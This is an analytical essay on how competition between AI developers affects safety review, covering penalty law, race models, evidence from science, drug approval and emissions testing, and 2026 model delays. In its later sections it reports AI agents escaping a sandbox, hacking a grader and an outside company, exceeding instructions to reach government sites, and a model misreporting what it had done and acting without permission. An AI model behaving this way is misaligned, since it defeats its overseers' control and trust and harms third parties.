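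California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own safety framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty "a high ceiling for penalties" and expects it to encourage companies to comply. The penalty might be high for a small company, but the heaviest duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, for which $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.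 A single maximum penalty is a thousandth of that amount.

Lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

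To apply current penalties to the worked example, we can treat its profits of 100 as $100 billion. Cutting review then gains a company $30 billion and adds $10 billion in expected incident costs. California would have to prove 20,000 violations to cancel out the $20 billion difference. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. Even if that fine were certain, the total cost would be $11.5 billion, so cutting review would still be profitable.

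The European fine could matter more for small shortcuts. If skipping a test carries a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the average cost is 0.3% of annual turnover, or about one day's worth. A company might decide that saving two days of testing isn't worth that. It would probably take the shortcut if it expected the earlier launch to win it a market.

The laws' effect depends on more than the size of the fines. SB 53 bans companies from retaliating against employees who report safety concerns, and requires large developers to let staff report them anonymously. This makes it more likely that someone will find out about a skipped test. But the penalty for breaking a safety framework applies to promises the company wrote itself, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

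People harmed by an AI system may also sue. Choi and colleagues calculate how much of the harm a company should have to pay for:

*ideal liability = harm to society ÷ (1 + benefit to consumers for each unit of the company's profit)*

If an incident does 100 units of harm, and consumers gain 3 for every 1 the company earns, the company should be liable for 25 units. It receives only a quarter of the product's total benefit, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might hold back products that are worth the risk. Liability at this level would fix the incentives of a company without rivals. It wouldn't end a race between companies, because each would still gain by taking customers from its rivals, and that gain doesn't benefit the public.

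A rule about the review itself might work better than a larger fine, depending on what it requires. In the preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) compares a minimum safety standard with a compulsory waiting period. The standard works because no company can get ahead by releasing a model that doesn't meet it. But a waiting period leads companies to release worse models, because they declare them finished earlier to start the wait sooner. This result assumes that nobody improves a model during the wait. If reviewers found faults in that time and the company had to fix them, a waiting period could make models safer.

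Voluntary agreements do little to change companies' incentives. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. More safety work would still help. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that each company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the companies cancel part of the benefit by raising the share they devote to making AI more capable from 50% to 75%.

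### What nobody has measured

All these results depend on how much a company gains by being first, and none of the models measures it. Choi and colleagues try a range of market shares. Gan chose a value at which three competing companies would spend half their computing power on research, as they do in the starting scenario. At that value, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Halving the strength of the advantage lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. Gan's results therefore aren't evidence that first-mover advantage is large, because Gan assumed it was.

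Qi's formulas are just as sensitive. Suppose a model closes 63% of the gap to its best possible quality in its first year of development, and a year's delay reduces the value of future profits by about 10%. A company with no rival would release after 29 months. With one rival, the first release comes after about nine months if the split is 60/40, and after less than three months if it is 80/20.

The real advantage may be smaller than executives believe. Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright's argument that user data may give a company little lasting advantage if rivals can get similar data, or if more data soon stops improving models much. Mills reported that AI companies worry about losing customers to cheaper models that anyone can download, which suggests that switching isn't very hard for some customers.

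Whether a company cuts its review, though, depends more on how large its executives believe the advantage of being first is than on its actual size. Sam Schillace told his Microsoft colleagues that a few weeks could decide the long-term winner, and someone who believes that will hurry even if it's wrong. If companies overestimate the advantage, they are taking extra risks for a smaller reward than they expect, and good evidence about its size might persuade some of them to slow down without any new law.

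The other two numbers in the rule are also uncertain. The worked example assumes that a short review raises the chance of an incident from 5% to 15%. If it raised the chance only to 6%, an incident would have to cost the company more than 3,000, or 30 times the whole market's profits, to deter it from choosing the short review. The company's own loss is hard to estimate because it depends on whether customers leave, whether victims win in court and whether anyone can trace the harm to the missing test.

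First-mover advantage would be the easiest of the three to study, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. They could find similar products that rivals released a few weeks or months apart, and track how many customers the first company still had a year later. They would need to allow for differences in quality and price, and companies would have to share their customer numbers.

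## Experiments and measured effects of competition in other fields

Nobody can run a clean test of whether competition weakens safety review. It would require many similar AI companies, a new rival for half of them, and a count of the dangerous faults that reviewers in each half missed. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and ChatGPT's release put all of them under pressure at once, leaving no unaffected company for comparison. The models also became far more capable over the following years, which could have changed review even without competition. And because companies keep their reviews private, outsiders can't count what the reviewers catch or miss.

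Researchers have measured the effects of competition more successfully in fields with thousands of similar cases and good records of quality. They have also run experiments in which volunteers compete in a fictional AI race.

### People playing an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more points straight away.

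The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but the players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who had made the unsafe choice half the time faced a 30% chance.

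In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would average about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Playing unsafe was therefore reasonable for both players when the risk was low, but very bad for the pair when it was high. Players often chose unsafe in all three groups.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked gambling would play more safely than others. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later and then looked for other patterns in the choices.

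The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

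Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of players who follow simple rules, such as playing safe at first and then copying the rival. It roughly reproduced the differences between the groups. But they chose the rules after seeing how people had played, so the match isn't an independent test of the model.

The experiment's main limitation is that it varied the risk but not the competition. Every player had a rival, so it can't show whether people would have played more safely alone. Earlier experiments with contests come closer to testing this. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in those experiments often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the results depended on the details of the contest.

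The copying is still relevant to AI companies, because a competitor clause would permit it. Players who cut corners in the game risked only their own points, whereas much of the harm from an AI company's shortcuts can fall on other people, which should make the company less careful than the players were. But the players also had no regulators, reviewers or reputation to restrain them.

### Scientists racing to publish

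In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied real races between scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. They can improve the result by spending longer on the crystal or the model. They deposit the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

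The archive's software scores every structure the same way. Hill and Stein combined three of its measures into one index: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientists had set aside, and how many of its chemical bonds have implausible angles. The index measures how well the scientists did the work, regardless of how important the protein is, and AI safety review has no comparable score.

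Rivalry was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race when two teams had worked on nearly identical proteins and the second had deposited its structure before the first team's became public. About 8% of the 16,215 structures from ordinary laboratories met this test. But the test misses rivals who gave up early and cases where scientists feared rivals who did not exist. For their main analysis, Hill and Stein therefore used the features of each protein to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure, since proteins with higher predicted citations should attract more teams.

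Proteins near the top of this ranking of promise (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, taking 11% less time. The resulting structures were lower in quality by 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter.

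The difficulty of promising proteins seems to explain only part of the quality gap. Allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear a rival. Difficulty alone should have harmed their work on promising proteins as much as it harmed other scientists' work, but the decline in quality was much smaller, and they spent longer on those proteins instead of hurrying. After subtracting these groups' results, Hill and Stein estimated that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months.

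The genomics groups finished their structures more than a year sooner than other scientists on average, and the quality was generally as good or better. Part of the reason is that they worked on simpler proteins and seldom had a paper to write. Someone judging by completion times alone would have picked the wrong group as careless.

The most direct comparison gives a weaker result. Scientists finished structures that were actually in a race about five months sooner than others, but the quality was nearly the same. Hill and Stein think this is because their record of races doesn't reliably show what scientists feared at the time. If a team hurried because it feared a rival who never appeared, the record counts it as having had no competition.

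To get around this, they used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than other proteins. They estimated that an increase of 3.3 points in the chance of a race shortens the work by about two months and lowers its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This holds only if competition alone explains the difference in quality between work on human proteins and work on others. Human proteins are no more complex, but scientists might also hurry because doctors need the results. The evidence that competition sped up the work is therefore firmer than the evidence that it lowered quality.

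In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them either that another team was very probably working on the same thing or that almost certainly nobody was. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the rest. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six that included repeating key experiments and reviewing the computer code. For the most substantial checks, the drop was 5% to 10%.

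These scientists said they would cut about a third of their time but only a small part of their checking. But they were predicting their own behavior, and may not have wanted to admit to carelessness. Only about one in ten of those invited completed the survey. When Hill and Stein extended the survey to other sciences, 10 of the 11 estimates showed fewer checks under competition.

People will evidently hurry even for a modest advantage. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that scientific teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations. If the winner gets 100 citations and the loser 79, the split is about 56/44, which is a smaller first-mover advantage than those that start a race in some of the economic models. Losing teams were also less likely to publish in top journals, which may matter more to a career.

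A poor protein structure seldom endangers anyone, and other scientists can replace it. Later work closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, although the first improvement took three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that redoing structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI reviewers might refuse to drop checks that a biologist would skip, because harm from an AI model can be permanent, but they also work for companies with far more money at stake.

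### Drug reviewers with a deadline

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have deadlines but no rival trying to approve the same drug first. In 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

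In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the FDA's drug review deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that got more time and scrutiny. The FDA replied that the deadlines were only guidelines, which managers could miss.

The agency also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted them and published new figures, but argued that the FDA's own records had errors too and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the revised version, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a later warning or other action over a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs. Each one changes the rate by more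 than a percentage point, so a few errors in the dates or outcomes could noticeably change it.

The argument continued after Carpenter and three colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the follow-up contained clear errors and left out other obvious explanations for the link. They reran the analysis with corrected data and additional variables, and disputed the result.

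One possible explanation is that reviewers approve straightforward drugs early, so those still under review near the deadline are the worrying ones. Comparing these drugs with others that took even longer partly addresses this, since the slowest cases were presumably at least as difficult. But a drug may take longer because its maker was slow to supply data, which doesn't make the drug more dangerous.

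If Carpenter was right, a deadline can make reviewers miss dangers even without competition. OpenAI's testers also faced a deadline with GPT-4o, though they had a week and the drug reviewers had months. The FDA's reviewers work for a public agency that doesn't sell the drugs, so they have less reason than a company's staff to let a doubtful product through. Carpenter's study is the least reliable of the studies in other fields because its data are disputed, and it doesn't test competition.

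### Car inspectors with rivals nearby

New York State has private garages, dealers and gas stations test cars' emissions at a price the state sets. Since they can't charge less than their rivals, they have to compete on service, and most drivers want their cars to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 testing stations. They found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. For most stations, losing a customer also meant losing valuable repair work.

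Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each one raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for its make, model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Since 93% of cars passed, about 7,000 out of 100,000 would normally fail, and with one more rival nearby, roughly 90 of those would pass. The first rival had about three times this effect.

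Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that cheating explained the higher pass rates. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's stored data before the test, but this leaves some of the car's own checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from 2000 or earlier and only one for later models, which made older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars but had practically no effect for the newer ones.

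This is strong evidence that stations were manipulating the test, because a real difference between neighborhoods would probably not stop at the 2001 models. It also suggests that a small rule change can remove much of the effect of competition. An AI company could similarly give reviewers under pressure fewer ways to turn a fail into a pass by setting its pass marks before testing begins and requiring tests on the final version of a model.

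New stations responded to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established stations did. The new stations had few regular customers, and 40% closed within a year. Competition had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. Pressure on a reviewer seems to depend on how easily the customer can leave, as well as on the number of rivals.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, mostly for city governments, universities and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when other stations were nearby. The estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each nearby station. That counts against the idea that areas with more stations simply have cleaner cars. But nearby stations shouldn't have affected these pass rates, so fleet vehicles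 in areas with more stations probably differed from those elsewhere in some way that the analysis missed.

Emissions stations and a company's safety reviewers are both paid by someone who wants a pass. But a station's customers can go to a competitor, while an AI product team usually can't choose different in-house reviewers. External testers are more like the stations if developers can choose between them and give more work to the lenient ones. Bennett and colleagues mention a similar case in finance, where Becker and Milbourn found that credit ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. The companies being rated paid the agencies, and the higher ratings gave investors less accurate information.

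The fleet stations were the true in-house reviewers in this study, and they passed fewer cars than stations open to the public, even after adjusting for the type of car. In-house review therefore isn't necessarily lenient. But a city government gains little by passing a polluting van, while an AI company that passes a doubtful model may beat its rivals to a large market.

### Quality that customers can see

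Competition can also improve quality. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more rivals kept more goods in stock, so customers were more likely to find what they wanted. Studies of factories and other retailers found the opposite.

In the favorable cases, customers can see the improvement and go elsewhere if it's missing. Drivers could also go elsewhere if they didn't like the result of an emissions test, so competition gave them the results they wanted but made the air dirtier for everyone else. Competition is likely to have similarly mixed effects in AI, because customers notice false answers but mostly don't notice when a model helps someone with weapons. Some customers may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

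## When developers delayed or withheld models despite competition

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both postponed the training or release of powerful models while competing for the same customers and investors, which suggests that competition does not always weaken review. Both companies gave their reasons publicly, but outsiders can check only part of what they said.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

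Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June to release them generally, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it shared them only with a few partners that defend computer systems against hackers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) takes these dates from a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

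Outsiders can confirm about half of the delay. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April, after deciding against a general release, so the wait from April to June was visible at the time. The only evidence for the February date is Amodei's statement.

Amodei also had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large, because he was listing nine decisions he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. But a lead in AI does shrink quickly. By October, Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay probably harmed Anthropic less than going without the model for four months would have, since a company's own staff can keep using a model it doesn't sell.

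### OpenAI pauses training and drops a release

OpenAI slowed down after an accident in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them.

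On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

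OpenAI's training pause didn't delay GPT-6 Astra for long, if at all. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some of the training had restarted by the time of the announcement, and that Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon, though he thought the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI launched Astra 16 days after the announcement.

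The new safeguards may cost OpenAI more than the two weeks did. The company wanted its monitoring system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. OpenAI's operating loss had already grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second.

The accident is well established because another company was the victim, but what happened during the pause is much harder to verify. Liu quotes people online who asked how anyone outside OpenAI could tell a safety pause from a training run that had gone badly.

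In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

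On September 28, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. During internal testing, researchers found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described these findings in an interview with the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

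Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that review can still stop a launch. Testers found a fault, the head of safety systems described it publicly, and OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone.

The commercial cost was probably modest, though. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, so customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for a newer model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

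The Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects scientists' comments for journalists, asked several researchers about the decision for its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

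### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Release comes well after the start of training, and Anthropic hadn't announced a release date, although some headlines described the delay as a pause in the model's release.

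Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights harder to steal. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.) Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Instead, the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

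Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model until it could test it further. It would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

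Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed, estimating that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

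The two claims are about different things, since a model can come out several weeks late while the research behind it barely slows. The estimate also leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. If 100 more people spend six weeks improving security and alignment, the next model could be much safer even if dangerous abilities arrive only three days later. But if the forecasters are right, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than Amodei implied.

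The forecasters thought another of Anthropic's promises might matter more. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic won't use a model that advances the state of the art in research to make future models more capable for the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that if developers kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

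Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

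Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It's hard to know how much of the rise was due to the delay. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

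People worried about AI safety also criticised the company. On November 18, the day before its shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision to drop a promise to pause. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters the next day.

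The delay addresses only a small part of this criticism, because it gives Anthropic more time before one training run, while the signatories objected to the race itself. It is also unclear whether the criticism caused the delay. Training was due to start in November, so Anthropic may have postponed it before the statement came out. The critics could more easily have influenced when and how Amodei announced the delay.

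### Agreeing on limits

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry. The number of signatures suggests that many insiders don't think their employers feel free to wait. But the statement is about the speed of AI research as a whole and doesn't describe any particular review.

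Amodei's September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

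He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some forms would be legally difficult, so companies would need the government's help. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the day he published the essay. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding one.

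OpenAI had been considering something similar. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told employees he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rivals, though getting them to agree could be hard. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

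These proposals treat competition as the main obstacle. In some of the economic models, a company will wait if it has good evidence that its rival is waiting, but in others an agreement also needs penalties.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move computing power from research that makes AI more capable to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, by about a year. An auditor can count chips more easily than judge whether a company's safety tests were thorough. But companies might disagree about which research counts as safety work, since a method that makes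 a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful.

A public call for an agreement is weak evidence of restraint, because a company gives up almost nothing until the others accept. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf noted that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. An agreed slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. That is a good reason not to let the leading company write the terms, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere or unwise.

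### Why a company might wait

A company may delay a model because it cares about safety, fears legal consequences, has a product that isn't good enough, or is far enough ahead of its competitors to wait. More than one of these reasons can apply at once. In the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that aren't obvious.

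A good explanation for OpenAI holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is that the product wasn't ready. Users will eventually notice if an AI agent lies about what it did, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold the model back. That explanation fits Mythos less well, because a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws would appeal to many buyers, while much of the harm from its misuse would fall on other people. Competition gives companies the least reason to prevent that kind of harm, so the Mythos delay is the more impressive act of restraint.

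Fear of the law could plausibly explain every delay after June 2026. That month, Parekh writes, the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Both companies therefore knew the government might act if they released a model it considered too dangerous. Anthropic had started holding Mythos back four months earlier, so the government's action can't have been the original reason, though the company may have foreseen it. OpenAI had also broken into another company's systems, and had to consider how courts, lawmakers and customers would respond if that happened again.

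A comfortable lead could explain Anthropic's delays, but it is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and Liu reports that some OpenAI investors were disappointed. Revenue doesn't show whose models were better, but OpenAI was behind commercially and had a lot to lose by falling further behind.

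Developers don't start a big training run every week, so an announced delay may also overlap with a gap that would have occurred anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need the time and computing power for the later stages. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

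Another commenter said that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic could delay its next model without falling behind its main rival, and we can infer little from the delay about what it would do in a closer race.

Several kinds of evidence would help separate these explanations:

- **Training plans from before the delay.** If a plan from September already had a gap in December, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks.
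- **Use of staff and chips during the wait.** A company that moves them to safety work has made a bigger sacrifice than one that moves them to another product.
- **A rival's launch.** A company that keeps waiting after a competitor overtakes it probably isn't relying on its lead.
- **The reason for restarting.** If a company restarts because a safeguard passed a test it had set beforehand, the delay was probably about safety. If it restarts on a date it had chosen in advance and nobody can say what improved, a natural gap is more likely.

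January 2027 will be an early test of Anthropic's commitment, because Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. The evaluators working inside the company could report whether its security and alignment improved, and whether anyone proposed an extension and was overruled. Fear of regulators could still explain a single extension, but an extension would be much stronger evidence of commitment than the original announcement.

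### Whether early release finds what review misses

Some people in the field argue that early release reveals faults that only real users will discover, as Microsoft argued about Bing Chat. If they are right, holding a model back can make it less safe.

The argument is sound for rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in every 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the company releases the chatbot to 100,000 people who have ten conversations each, they will see it about ten times. Users also do things that testers never thought of. Barez told the Science Media Centre that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Baronchelli added that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave as a group.

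Whether this is worth doing depends on how severe the harm is. If each of the ten answers costs somebody $50, the company learns about the fault after $500 of harm and can repay the victims. If each helps somebody do $1 billion of damage, the total is $10 billion, and refunds can't undo it. A single severe misuse can outweigh what the company learns from the other 999,999 conversations.

Early release is also worse at revealing deliberate misuse than at revealing mistakes, because a user who gets useful instructions for an attack has good reason not to report it, while one who gets a wrong answer may complain. Experts can look for ways to misuse a model without a public launch, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5.

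The cases so far give the argument only modest support. Meta withdrew Galactica three days after its launch, when the public had shown that its summaries of research were unreliable. Meta learned this with little permanent harm. But Google and OpenAI didn't need the public to discover the problems with Bard and GPT-6.1 Astra. Google's employees found Bard's dangerous diving advice before the public could use it, and OpenAI's testers caught Astra's dishonesty without releasing the model.

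Learning from users also requires someone to act on their reports, which Daniel Kokotajlo says didn't happen when Microsoft tested Bing in India. A company that wants to call a release an experiment could say beforehand how many people will get the product, which faults would lead the company to withdraw it, and who will decide. The company should also keep the model on its own servers so that it can withdraw it.

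Anthropic could learn from outsiders without giving everyone access to Mythos. It chose partners who worked on cyber defence, so they had experience of real systems and little reason to attack them. Limiting access this way makes sense when a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but trusted partners may miss tricks that a criminal would try. Anthropic therefore also needed people to attack its safeguards before the general release.

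Keeping a model inside the company doesn't make every experiment safe. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model behind OpenAI's August slowdown was unreleased when it escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Hugging Face bore the consequences of a test it hadn't agreed to join. Developers need to review the safety of models this capable before testing them, as well as before releasing them.
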